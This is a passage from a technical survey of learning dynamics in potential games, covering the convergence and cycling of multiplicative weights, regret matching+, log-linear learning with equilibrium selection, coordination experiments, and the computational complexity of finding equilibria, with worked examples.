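$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \eta(2p-1).$$

Near $p = 1/2$, each round multiplies the distance from $1/2$ by about $1-\eta/2$. Steps below 4 therefore bring the players towards the mixed equilibrium, while larger steps make them overshoot by more each time. They can alternate forever between $p$ and $1-p$ if

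$$\eta = \frac{2}{2p-1}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the right-hand side exceeds 4 for every $p$ other than $1/2$. For instance, with a step of about 5.49, the players alternate between $p = 0.9, q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.1, q = 0.9$. Φ stays at 0.18, although each player would gain by making the same move alone. The proof's limit of 4 is thus exact for this game.

Players who start near this line, but not on it, move away from it. The sum of the two log-odds has the same sign as $p+q-1$ and changes by $2\eta(p+q-1)$ in each round. If the sum is positive, it therefore keeps growing and the players end at (Top, Left), and if it is negative, it keeps falling and they end at (Bottom, Right). Near the cycle in the example, the distance from the line roughly doubles each round, so if $q$ starts at 0.101 instead of 0.1, the players are close to a match after about ten rounds.

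*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that such cycles exist in a game with two drivers and two roads, where the cost of each road is half the number of drivers on it. This is the matching game with one player's actions relabelled, since the drivers want to be on different roads. The paper's step size corresponds to η = 5. It shows that almost all starts in which both drivers have the same mixed strategy lead to a two-cycle, in which each driver's probability of taking the first road alternates between about 0.145 and 0.855.

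In a second game, one road's cost is 1.4 times the other's at the same level of use. Palaiopanos and colleagues find a cycle of length three. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, this implies cycles of every length and chaos, with uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate.

These results also assume that the two drivers start with the same mixed strategy. If their strategies differ at all, the difference between their log-odds grows every round in both games, by 10 times the difference between their probabilities in the first game and 24 times in the second. The drivers eventually settle on different roads, which is a pure equilibrium. Only a set of starting points with zero area therefore leads to the published cycles and chaos. A cycle can still look stable if the step size is very large. With η = 40 in the matching game, a small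 deviation from the two-cycle takes about four million rounds to double.

### The linear version of multiplicative weights

A common variant multiplies each probability by $1 + \eta v_i(a)$ instead of $e^{\eta v_i(a)}$. The two are almost the same for small steps, but differ greatly for large ones. At $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ in the matching game, the odds of Top are 9 to 1. The linear rule multiplies them by

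$$\frac{1+0.1\eta}{1+0.9\eta},$$

which is more than 1/9 however large η is, so the probability of Top never drops below 1/2. The exponential rule multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.8\eta}$, which has no positive lower limit.

Palaiopanos and colleagues explain the linear rule's behaviour with an inequality by Baum and Eagon about polynomials with non-negative coefficients, whose variables are the probabilities in several distributions. Multiplying each probability by the polynomial's derivative with respect to it, then rescaling each distribution to sum to one, increases the polynomial's value unless all the probabilities stay the same. The inequality also underlies the Baum–Welch algorithm, which statisticians use to fit hidden Markov models.

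In an identical-interest game with non-negative payoffs, expected Φ is a polynomial of this kind, and its derivatives are the utility vectors. If we add $1/\eta$ to every payoff, the derivatives become $1/\eta + v_i(a)$, and after rescaling, the Baum–Eagon step is the linear rule. Expected Φ therefore rises even if all players move at once, without requiring $\eta \le 1/L$. If the rest points are isolated and every action starts with positive probability, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

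Palaiopanos and colleagues state the result for every congestion game and every step size that keeps the multipliers positive, even if players have different step sizes. But their proof equates each player's costs with the derivatives of the potential, omitting a term that depends only on the other players' strategies. This term cancels in the exponential rule but changes the effective step size in the linear rule, so the result is false for some large step sizes.

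For example, suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and each road costs its users 0 if at most five drivers take it and 1 otherwise. (Replacing 0 with a tiny positive cost makes no real difference.) Each driver takes Road A with probability 0.6, multiplies the probability of each road by 1 minus 0.99 times its expected cost, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The expected cost is about 0.73 on Road A and 0.27 on Road B, so the probability of Road A falls to 0.36. This is further from 1/2 than 0.6 was, and Φ falls from −1.47 to −1.70. The Baum–Eagon argument can be made to work for small enough steps, and it covers every permitted step in both of the two-driver games above.

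### Pure equilibria and noisy payoffs

Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, show that multiplicative weights leads to pure equilibria in almost all congestion games with finitely many players. According to Heliou and colleagues, the result means that after an initial phase the players are at a pure equilibrium for a share of time arbitrarily close to 1, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Palaiopanos and colleagues note that the proof concerns randomised versions of the rule and requires a small enough step.

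So far the players have observed exact utility vectors. Heliou and colleagues let them observe only noisy estimates based on the actions the others actually play. They assume that the game is generic, meaning that small changes in payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. The noise must have mean zero given past play, and the probability of an error larger than $z$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/z^q$ for some $q > 2$. In round $t$, the players multiply each action's estimate by a weight proportional to $1/t^\beta$ and add the result to that action's running score. They choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

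If β is greater than $1/q$ and at most 1, their current mixed strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one. Noisier estimates thus require weights that shrink faster. If the limit is pure and β is below 1, the probability of any other action falls at least as fast as

$$b\,e^{-c\,t^{1-\beta}}$$

for some positive constants $b$ and $c$. The proof uses the stochastic approximation method from the previous section to compare the learning process with the replicator equation. Since that equation has rest points that are not equilibria, a separate argument shows that play cannot converge to them.

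Under bandit feedback, players observe only the payoff of the action they chose. They can estimate the utility vector by dividing that payoff by the probability of the action and entering zero for the other actions. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance is very large when some probabilities are tiny. Heliou and colleagues therefore have each player choose uniformly at random with a small probability ε. For fixed ε, the strategies converge to an approximate equilibrium, and the error goes to zero as ε does. If ε shrinks at a suitable rate during play, the strategies converge to an exact Nash equilibrium with probability one. This last-iterate result is much stronger than what low regret guarantees, but it applies only to generic potential games.

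### How regret matching+ reaches equilibrium

Regret matching+ has no step size that players could reduce to prevent overshooting. Suppose the players in the matching game start at $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.4$ with no earlier regrets. Bottom would have earned the row player 0.6 instead of the expected 0.48, so Bottom's regret is 0.12, while the algorithm resets Top's negative regret to zero. The row player therefore moves to Bottom with certainty. The column player moves to Left for the same reason, and Φ drops from 0.48 to 0, even though the players started close to the mixed equilibrium.

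The players' next moves are less extreme because the regrets from the mismatch are larger than the earlier ones, so later rounds change the proportions of the accumulated regrets less. This has the same effect as a small step size. In the following two rounds, $p$ is about 0.89 and then 0.53, and Φ rises to 0.19 and then 0.50.

If only one player moves, Φ always rises unless that player already has a best response. Let $g(a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ minus the player's current expected payoff, $r(a)$ the old regret and $r'(a)$ the new one. The next strategy is proportional to $r'$, so the player's gain is

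$$\frac{\sum_a r'(a)\,g(a)}{\sum_a r'(a)}.$$

The current strategy is proportional to $r$, and the average of $g$ under it is zero, so we can replace $r'(a)$ in the numerator by $r'(a) - r(a)$. None of the resulting terms is negative, because regret can rise only for actions with positive $g$ and fall only for those with negative $g$. The regret of the best action rises by the full best-response gap, which is also its $g$. The gain is therefore at least

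$$\frac{\text{gap}^2}{\sum_a r'(a)}.$$

This is where low regret becomes useful. If payoffs vary by at most 1 and each player has at most $m$ actions, the regrets in the denominator add up to at most $m\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues let the players take turns and update only if their gap exceeds ε. Each round with an update then raises Φ by at least $\varepsilon^2/(m\sqrt{t})$. If $T$ such rounds take place, the total rise is at least $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{T}/m$. It cannot exceed the range $R$ of Φ, so

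$$T \le \frac{m^2R^2}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

After that, the players stay at an ε-Nash equilibrium. If they take turns but always update, they still reach one within order $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, with a constant that also depends on their initial gaps.

If regrets stayed bounded instead of growing like $\sqrt{t}$, order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds would be enough. Anagnostides and colleagues keep them bounded by multiplying all regrets by a fixed factor below 1 after each round. Nobody knows whether ordinary regret matching+ can produce regrets of order $\sqrt{t}$ in potential games.

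When all players move at once, large regrets help instead, because they keep the moves small. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that each round raises Φ once the players' regret vectors are long enough. In each round, the squared length of each player's regret vector grows by at least the square of that player's gap, so the players cannot cycle forever with small regrets and large gaps. The bound is again of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ if the regrets start at a suitable positive level, or if the game is symmetric and all players start with the same strategy. For general potential games with regrets that start at zero, the proven bound is weaker, of order $1/\varepsilon^8$.

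Ordinary regret matching has no such guarantee, because a good action can have a large negative regret from earlier rounds. If an action has a regret of −1,000 and would now earn 1 more per round than the player's current strategy, the player does not use it until its regret reaches zero, which takes 1,000 rounds. Regret matching+ resets negative regrets to zero every round, so the action gains probability in the next round.

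## Noisy choice and the selection of potential maximisers

Under the learning rules described so far, the equilibrium that players reach depends largely on where they start. If players sometimes choose worse actions by mistake, they can leave any equilibrium, and the potential then determines how much time they spend at each.

### Log-linear learning

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, and game theorists now call it log-linear learning or logit dynamics. In each round, one randomly chosen player revises while the others repeat their last actions. If the current joint action is $a$, the revising player $i$ chooses action $b_i$ with probability

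$$\frac{e^{u_i(b_i, a_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_{c_i} e^{u_i(c_i, a_{-i})/\tau}}.$$

The exponential form resembles multiplicative weights, but the choice depends only on the others' last actions, not on payoffs accumulated over past rounds. When the noise level τ > 0 is close to zero, the player almost always best-responds, and when it is large, the choice is nearly uniform. For example, if τ = 0.5, a revising player at (Bottom, Right) gets 1 by staying and 0 by switching, so the player switches with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 12%.

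Since every action has positive probability, the players can get from any joint action to any other. The share of rounds they spend at each joint action therefore converges to a long-run probability that does not depend on the start. In an exact potential game this probability is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\Phi(a)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{\Phi(b)/\tau}.$$

The proof uses detailed balance, which means that moves from $a$ to $b$ are as frequent in the long run as moves from $b$ to $a$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ differ only in player $i$'s action. Player $i$'s utility is Φ plus a term $d_i$ that player $i$ cannot influence, so $e^{d_i/\tau}$ cancels from the choice probability and we can write Φ in place of $u_i$. With $n$ players, the frequency of moves from $a$ to $b$ is then

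$$\pi(a)\,P(a \to b) = \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{e^{\Phi(a)/\tau}\, e^{\Phi(b)/\tau}}{Z \sum_{c_i} e^{\Phi(c_i, a_{-i})/\tau}}.$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, because the other players' actions are the same in both. If all such flows balance, π stays the same from one round to the next, so it is the long-run distribution.

We can replace every player's utility with the same Φ at the same noise level only if the potential is exact. Players must revise one at a time because the argument covers only pairs of joint actions that differ in one player's action. They need not revise equally often, since player $i$'s chance of revising appears in both flows. According to *Priority Coordination Games* (2026), these chances affect the long-run distribution at high noise levels if the game has no exact potential.

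### Low noise and long waits

In the unequal coordination game at τ = 0.5, the weights $e^{\Phi/\tau}$ are $e^4 \approx 54.6$ for (Top, Left), $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for (Bottom, Right) and 1 for each mismatch. Dividing by their sum gives long-run probabilities of about 85% for (Top, Left), 12% for (Bottom, Right) and 3% for the two mismatches together. The last column of the table gives the average number of rounds that players starting at (Bottom, Right) need to reach (Top, Left).

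| τ | (Top, Left) | (Bottom, Right) | Mismatches | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 12% | 3% | 18 |
| 0.25 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.07% | 112 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 44,000 |

A joint action is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not go to zero as τ goes to zero. The ratio of the long-run probabilities of joint actions $a$ and $b$ is $e^{(\Phi(a)-\Phi(b))/\tau}$, so in an exact potential game the stochastically stable joint actions are exactly the maximisers of Φ. If there are several, as in the matching game, they are equally likely. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, describe log-linear learning as the only rule known to lead to a potential maximiser rather than just to some equilibrium, though they also discuss several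 of its variants.

The waits grow because the players can leave (Bottom, Right) only if one of them makes a mistake that lowers their own payoff by 1. At low noise, a revising player does this with probability of about $e^{-1/\tau}$. From the resulting mismatch, the players are about equally likely to go back or to go on to (Top, Left), so they need two such mistakes on average, which takes about $2e^{1/\tau}$ rounds. At τ = 0.05, that is almost a billion rounds. In general, the wait grows exponentially in the drop in Φ that the players have to cross, divided by τ.

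Raising the noise τ shortens the wait but can keep players away from the maximiser most of the time, especially when there are many. Suppose 20 players share a payoff equal to the number of them who choose action A rather than B. At τ = 0.5 each player chooses A 88% of the time, but all 20 choose it in only 8% of rounds. Maddux and colleagues keep play near the maximum in large games by making τ fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of players.

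Φ does not measure welfare, so the selected equilibrium may be a bad one. In one Stag Hunt, two players get 3 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 2. One potential for this game is 2 if both hunt hare, 1 if both hunt stag and 0 otherwise. These are the same numbers as in the unequal coordination game, so at τ = 0.5 both players hunt hare in 85% of rounds, although both would be better off if both hunted stag.

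Garrido-Merchán computed the exact long-run distribution for a stag hunt and also found that vanishing noise selects hare. Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric two-by-two game means its action is the better response to an opponent who plays each action with equal probability. The result depends on the players caring only about expected payoffs. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that when the safer equilibrium differs from the one with higher payoffs, large populations select the safer one if their taste for risk is below a threshold and the higher-payoff one if it is above.

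### Simultaneous revision

If both players in the matching game revise in every round, each of the four joint actions has a long-run probability of 1/4 at every noise level τ, however small. The players therefore mismatch half the time. This happens because play splits into two separate sequences, as it does with simultaneous best responses, and neither sequence affects the other.

It might seem enough to give each player some chance of being the only one to revise. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, call a revision process regular if it meets this condition. But a regular process can still select the wrong equilibrium. Suppose three players choose between A and B, and all get the same payoff:

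| Players choosing B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common payoff | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The two equilibria are all-A, which maximises Φ, and all-B. To compare them, we can calculate the payoff loss $c$ of a move, which is the total payoff that the revising players give up compared with best responses to the others' current actions. The probability of the move shrinks roughly like $e^{-c/\tau}$.

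If players revise one at a time, moving from all-A to all-B requires a total loss of 6: the first player to switch loses 1, the second loses 5, and the third loses nothing. Moving back requires a loss of only 5, so all-A is harder to leave and is stochastically stable. Now suppose that two players sometimes revise together. At all-A, each expects the other to stay and so expects to lose only 1 by switching to B. Their expected losses total 2, although the joint switch lowers the common payoff from 6 to 0. The third player's best response then completes the move to all-B. Leaving all-B still requires a loss of 5, so all-B is now the only stochastically stable outcome.

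Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove that a weaker result still holds. If best responses by one player at a time can lead from every joint action to a strict equilibrium, then under any regular process all stochastically stable joint actions are strict equilibria. The proof uses a theorem from Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*. A joint action is stochastically stable if, among all trees of moves that lead to one joint action from every other, a tree with the lowest total weight leads to it. Given a tree that leads to any joint action other than a strict equilibrium, we can add a zero-weight best-response path from there to a strict equilibrium and delete the moves that this path replaces. One of the deleted moves left the strict equilibrium and so had positive weight, which means the new tree has a lower total weight.

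The word "strict" matters, as Alós-Ferrer and Netzer show with a game in which both players get 0 at (Bottom, Right) and 1 everywhere else. At (Top, Left) each player is indifferent between their two actions, so both may switch at once and land at (Bottom, Right), which is not an equilibrium. If each player independently revises with probability 1/2, they spend one round in 33 there even as τ goes to zero. The example contradicts a theorem in the 2010 paper, and Alós-Ferrer and Netzer correct the theorem.

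In some games, the timing of revisions does not affect selection. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove this in *Robust stochastic stability* for symmetric games with two actions per player in which an action becomes more attractive as more of the others choose it. In the unequal coordination game, for example, vanishing noise selects (Top, Left) even if both players always revise together. The three-player game above is not of this type, because B becomes less attractive when one other player chooses it and more attractive when two do.

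### Weighted and ordinal potentials

Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number does not change anyone's best responses, but it makes that player's mistakes rarer. This can change which equilibrium log-linear learning selects:

| Common payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 4 |

With this common payoff, the smallest payoff loss from leaving (Top, Left) is 3, when the column player switches. The smallest loss from leaving (Bottom, Right) is 2, when the row player switches. Vanishing noise therefore selects (Top, Left). If we double the row player's payoffs, the common payoff remains a weighted potential, but whichever player switches away from (Bottom, Right) now loses 4. The smallest loss from leaving (Top, Left) is still 3, so vanishing noise selects (Bottom, Right) instead. Doubling the row player's noise level as well would restore the original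 result.

With a generalised ordinal potential, the players may not even stay at an equilibrium. In Monderer and Shapley's example, the column player is indifferent at the only pure equilibrium, (Top, Right), and can switch to Left without losing any payoff, which starts a long improvement path back to the equilibrium. As τ goes to zero, the players spend half of all rounds at the equilibrium and a sixth at each of the other joint actions. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's theorem rules this out if all pure equilibria are strict, but it does not determine which of them the players will select.

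### Restricted actions and limited information

Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, ask which assumptions one can drop if one needs only to select potential maximisers, not to derive a formula for the long-run distribution. One assumption is that a revising player can choose any action, but a robot or a vehicle, for instance, may be able to move only to nearby positions.

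Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, gives an identical-interest game in which this matters:

| Common payoff | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Down | 10 | −10 | −10 |

Without restrictions, the column player can leave (Up, Right) by jumping to Left with resistance 9, and the row player then moves to Down with zero resistance. The return path has resistance 10, so (Down, Left) is selected as the noise vanishes. If the column player can move only between neighbouring columns, the step from Right to Centre has resistance 9, and so does the step from Centre to Left, because the player could have gone back to Right and earned 9. The total resistance is then 18, while that of the return path is still 10, so (Up, Right) becomes the stochastically stable outcome.

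Binary log-linear learning avoids the problem. The revising player draws one permitted alternative at random and makes a noisy choice between only that alternative and the current action. At (Up, Centre), a player who draws Left compares it only with Centre, which gives the same payoff, so the second step has zero resistance and the path's total resistance is again 9. Shamma reports a proof, joint with Marden, that only potential maximisers are stochastically stable under this rule.

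Another version works for players who observe only the payoffs they receive. As in the earlier rule for weakly acyclic games, they occasionally try a random action, but they decide whether to make it their usual action by a noisy choice between its payoff and the one they remember. As the noise vanishes, the rule again selects potential maximisers, provided that experiments become rare fast enough that players seldom experiment at the same time.

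### Minimum-effort experiments

Monderer and Shapley had already suggested the potential maximiser as a way to choose among equilibria, without any learning rule behind it. Their evidence came from the laboratory experiments of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each of $n$ players chooses an effort $e_i$ from 1 to 7 and, apart from a constant, earns

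$$u_i(e) = a \min_j e_j - b\,e_i.$$

If $a > b > 0$, the players are in equilibrium whenever they all choose the same effort, and they all prefer the equilibrium at 7. The potential is $a \min_j e_j - b\sum_j e_j$, which equals $(a - nb)e$ when everyone chooses $e$, so it is highest at 7 if $a > nb$ and at 1 if $a < nb$.

| Group | $a$ | $b$ | Effort that maximises Φ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
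| 14 to 16 players | $0.20 | $0.10 | 1 | the minimum fell to 1 in every group |
| 14 to 16 players | $0.20 | 0 | 7 | most players chose 7 |
| Fixed pairs | $0.20 | $0.10 | any common effort | 12 of 14 pairs reached 7 |
| Pairs with changing partners | $0.20 | $0.10 | any common effort | no stable pattern |

Large groups would drift downwards under log-linear learning because it takes fewer costly mistakes to lower the group's effort than to raise it. With 15 players at the same effort, one player who lowers theirs by a step loses $0.10, and the others then want to follow. For the group to move up a step, 14 players have to raise their effort, losing $0.10 each, before the last one wants to join them.

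Monderer and Shapley did not try to explain the fit and warned that it might be a coincidence. They proposed testing the idea on potential games whose potential has no intuitive meaning. The results for large groups are weak evidence, because simpler theories predict them too. When effort is free, choosing 7 is never worse than any other choice. When effort is costly, players who best-respond to the last minimum never raise it, so a few cautious players are enough to bring the whole group's effort down. For pairs, $a = nb$ and the potential gives no prediction, so it cannot explain why the fixed pairs succeeded.

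*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) compares several theories of equilibrium selection with these experiments and emphasises lock-in. As players become more certain of what the others will do, they experiment less, so a group can settle on an equilibrium because of its early history. In log-linear learning, by contrast, the noise stays constant and the starting point eventually stops mattering.

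In 2005, Goeree and Holt ran a sharper test by varying the cost of effort in two-player minimum-effort games with changing partners. The cost was either a quarter or three quarters of the gain from a higher minimum, so maximising the potential predicts high effort in the first case and low effort in the second. Both versions have the same equilibria and best responses, so theories that use only best responses predict no difference. Effort was much lower when it cost more. To allow for noise, Goeree and Holt maximise the expected potential plus a multiple of the entropy of the players' strategies. They then use the noise level estimated from the two-player games to predict behaviour in three-player games.

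## How long convergence can take

A rising potential guarantees that players who improve one at a time will eventually stop, but it limits the number of moves only if each move raises Φ by some minimum amount. If every move raises Φ by at least δ and Φ has range $R$, an improvement path has at most $R/\delta$ moves. In the game with three drivers, Φ lies between −75 and −55 and every gain is at least 5 minutes, so no path has more than four moves. If the travel times were arbitrary numbers with 100 binary digits, this bound could be around $2^{100}$, even though the game's description would still fit on a page.

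Convergence time depends heavily on how exact the equilibrium has to be. If players move only when they gain more than ε, they stop at an ε-Nash equilibrium after at most $R/\varepsilon$ moves.

### Pure equilibria and local search

Another algorithm might find a pure equilibrium without following a long sequence of improving moves. If we have a table of Φ for every joint action, we can find one by looking for the largest entry. But 50 drivers with two routes each have $2^{50}$ joint actions, while a list of the roads and their travel times may be short. We therefore ask whether any algorithm can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of that list.

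Computer scientists study such problems with the class PLS, short for polynomial local search. A problem in PLS asks for a local optimum, and there must be fast ways to compute the value of any candidate and to find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. In a congestion game, the candidates are the joint actions, the neighbours are single-player deviations and the value is Φ. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PLS. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) recount in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that the problem remains PLS-complete even when the players' actions are paths through a common network.

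Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for all of PLS. The result matters for learning because simulating a learning rule that reaches an equilibrium is one way to compute that equilibrium. Unless all PLS problems can be solved in polynomial time, no rule whose rounds a computer can simulate quickly can reach a pure equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every congestion game.

### Mixed equilibria at very fine precision

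Players who randomise could reach a mixed equilibrium instead, and finding any equilibrium cannot be harder than finding a pure one. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, pointed out that the hardness proofs for pure equilibria do not show that finding any equilibrium is hard, because the games in those proofs can have additional mixed equilibria that do not solve the original problem.

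The relevant complexity class is CLS (continuous local search), which Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced in 2011. A typical CLS problem is to find a point where gradient ascent on a smooth function stops making progress. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani later proved that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class that captures the search for fixed points of continuous functions.

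Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a possibly mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for this class. Their construction turns an arbitrary smooth function φ into a game. In its simplest form, two teams choose points $x$ and $y$ and share the payoff

$$-\|x-y\|^2 + c\,\varphi(x),$$

where $c$ is small. The squared distance makes each team imitate the other, so at an equilibrium both are concentrated in one small region. If φ slopes upwards there, the $x$-team can shift a distance $d$ uphill. The imitation loss is of order $d^2$ and the gain is proportional to $d$, so a small enough shift pays. Equilibria therefore lie only where φ is nearly flat or where the boundary blocks the way up.

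Babichenko and Rubinstein keep the number of actions small by letting a separate player choose each binary digit of a coordinate. Moving from 0111 to 1000 would then require four players to switch at once, so they also add a player who can make the move alone by overriding the last digits with a fixed pattern.

The result concerns exponentially fine precision, such as $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$ for a game whose description has length $n$. At coarse precision the problem is easy, because projected gradient ascent reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. This bound is polynomial in $n$ when ε is 0.01 or $1/n$, but each further binary digit of accuracy multiplies it by four, so at $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$ it is of order $4^n$.

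To prove CLS-completeness, Babichenko and Rubinstein needed payoffs that depend on five players at a time, but Anagnostides and colleagues prove that two at a time are enough. In their network coordination games, each player has two actions, plays an identical-interest game with every neighbour, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Finding an exact equilibrium is still CLS-complete, even though the potential contains no products of more than two probabilities. The same is true of network congestion games in which the travel time on each road is a fixed multiple of the number of users.

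Such a potential always reaches its maximum at a pure joint action, but the optimisation problem it encodes may have only interior solutions. In their proof, Anagnostides and colleagues therefore add control players whose behaviour determines how to read an equilibrium. If some control player mixes, the other players' probabilities give a solution directly. If all control players play pure actions, those actions are a local optimum of a version of the problem on a fine grid, from which one can also compute a solution.

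### A spiral for fictitious play

These results leave open whether a particular learning rule is fast at moderate precision, where gradient ascent is. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* shows that fictitious play is not, even with two players and a common payoff. Its smallest interesting example has four actions each:

| Common payoff | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
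|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium, pure or mixed, is the cell with payoff 7. Suppose the players start at (Row 4, Column 1), where they get 1, and take turns best-responding. The row player moves to Row 1 for a payoff of 2, then the column player moves to Column 4 for 3, and so on. They spiral inwards and reach 7 after six moves.

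Fictitious play follows the same path much more slowly. An action's score is the total payoff it would have earned against the opponent's past actions. In every round, each player picks the action with the highest score, and we assume ties go to the newer action.

After round 1, Row 1 has a score of 2 and Row 4 has 1, so the row player switches to Row 1. After round 2, Columns 1 and 4 both have a score of 3, and the column player switches to Column 4. The players now get 3, and the row player would do better with Row 3, which gives 4 against Column 4. But Row 1 has a score of 4 from the two rounds against Column 1, while Row 3 has 0. Row 3 gains 1 per round on Row 1, so it takes four rounds to catch up.

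The column player then faces the same problem on a larger scale. Column 4 has earned 3 in each of five rounds against Row 1, for a score of 15. Column 2 starts from 0 and gains 1 per round, so the players receive a payoff of 4 for 15 rounds.

| Payoff | Rounds in which they get it | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3–6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7–21 | 15 |
| 5 | 22–97 | 76 |
| 6 | 98–552 | 455 |
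| 7 | from 553 | no limit |

The pattern is general. Let $L_k$ be the number of rounds at payoff $k$. While the players get $k$, the action that would raise the payoff to $k+1$ starts with a score of 0 and gains 1 per round. The action it has to overtake earned $k-1$ in every round of the previous two stages. With $L_0 = 0$ and $L_1 = 1$, therefore,

$$L_k = (k-1)(L_{k-1} + L_{k-2}).$$

For example, $L_5 = 4 \times (15 + 4) = 76$. From payoff 3 on, each stage is more than $k-1$ times as long as the one before. A different tie-breaking rule does not help. If players keep their current action when scores are equal, they first get a payoff of 7 in round 1,026.

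Even after 552 rounds, the empirical frequencies are not very close to equilibrium. Each player could gain about 0.2 by deviating from them.

Larger versions wrap further layers around the spiral, so that $n$ actions per player give payoffs from 1 to $2n-1$. By the formula above, players with six actions first reach the top payoff after about 2.6 million rounds, and players with eight after about 59 billion. The theorem in the paper states that if the players start at payoff 1 and their frequencies form an ε-Nash equilibrium after $T$ rounds, then, up to a constant factor, $T$ is at least

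$$4^n\big((n/2-2)!\big)^4 + \frac{1}{n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

This holds for every tie-breaking rule and for every ε up to order $1/n^6$. If the players draw their first actions at random, they start at payoff 1 with probability $1/n^2$, so the expected number of rounds is at least the same expression divided by $n^2$.

The bound grows faster than exponentially in $n$, while $1/\varepsilon$ grows only polynomially. Gradient ascent would need a polynomial number of rounds to reach the same accuracy, so the delay comes from fictitious play rather than the difficulty of the game.

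### Regret matching and follow the regularised leader

Regret matching has the same weakness, since a player ignores an action until its regret is positive. In their 2025 paper on the rule, Anagnostides and colleagues run it on the spiral with one extra row and column. An action from a later part of the spiral would have earned nothing so far, so its regret is minus everything the player has earned. When it finally becomes the better action, the player has to wait for that regret to climb back to zero. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the wait is at least half the size of the negative regret, and that the players therefore spend at least

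$$\frac{(k-2)!}{2^{k-3}}$$

rounds in the stage for payoff $k$, from $k = 4$ on. With $m$ actions per player, reaching a $1/(2m)$-Nash equilibrium takes $m^{\Omega(m)}$ rounds, where $\Omega(m)$ stands for at least a constant times $m$. It makes no difference whether the players move simultaneously or take turns, and a modified game gives the same bound when they start by mixing uniformly. Regret matching+ avoids the problem and needs only order $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds if the players take turns.

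The players have low regret throughout this time. A player stuck at payoff $k$ could earn 1 more per round by switching, but would have earned far less in total by playing that action from the beginning. With payoffs up to $2m-1$, the standard regret bound implies that the average joint distribution is within $1/(2m)$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium after order $m^5$ rounds. The same rule can therefore take exponentially longer to reach one kind of equilibrium than the other.

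Follow the regularised leader also adds up all past payoffs, but it keeps some probability on many or all actions, which might let players discover the centre of the spiral early. On the original matrix, players who both start with uniform mixtures find the top payoff within a constant number of rounds. In their 2026 paper on this rule, Anagnostides and colleagues prevent this by adding a row and a column of large negative payoffs. After one round of uniform mixing, every action except the one at the start of the spiral has a much lower total payoff than that action.

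They then show that the players cannot skip a stage. If an action's total payoff is γ below that of the best action, its probability is at most

$$\frac{H}{\eta\gamma},$$

where η is the current step size and $H$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the regulariser. On the spiral, γ grows in proportion to the number of rounds $t$ for all actions that are not yet useful. If the step size is $1/t^\alpha$ with α below 1, the bound is of order $t^{\alpha-1}$, which goes to zero. When an action does catch up, the player moves to it within order $t^\alpha$ rounds, but the opponent needs order $t$ rounds to respond. Each switch is therefore complete before the next one starts.

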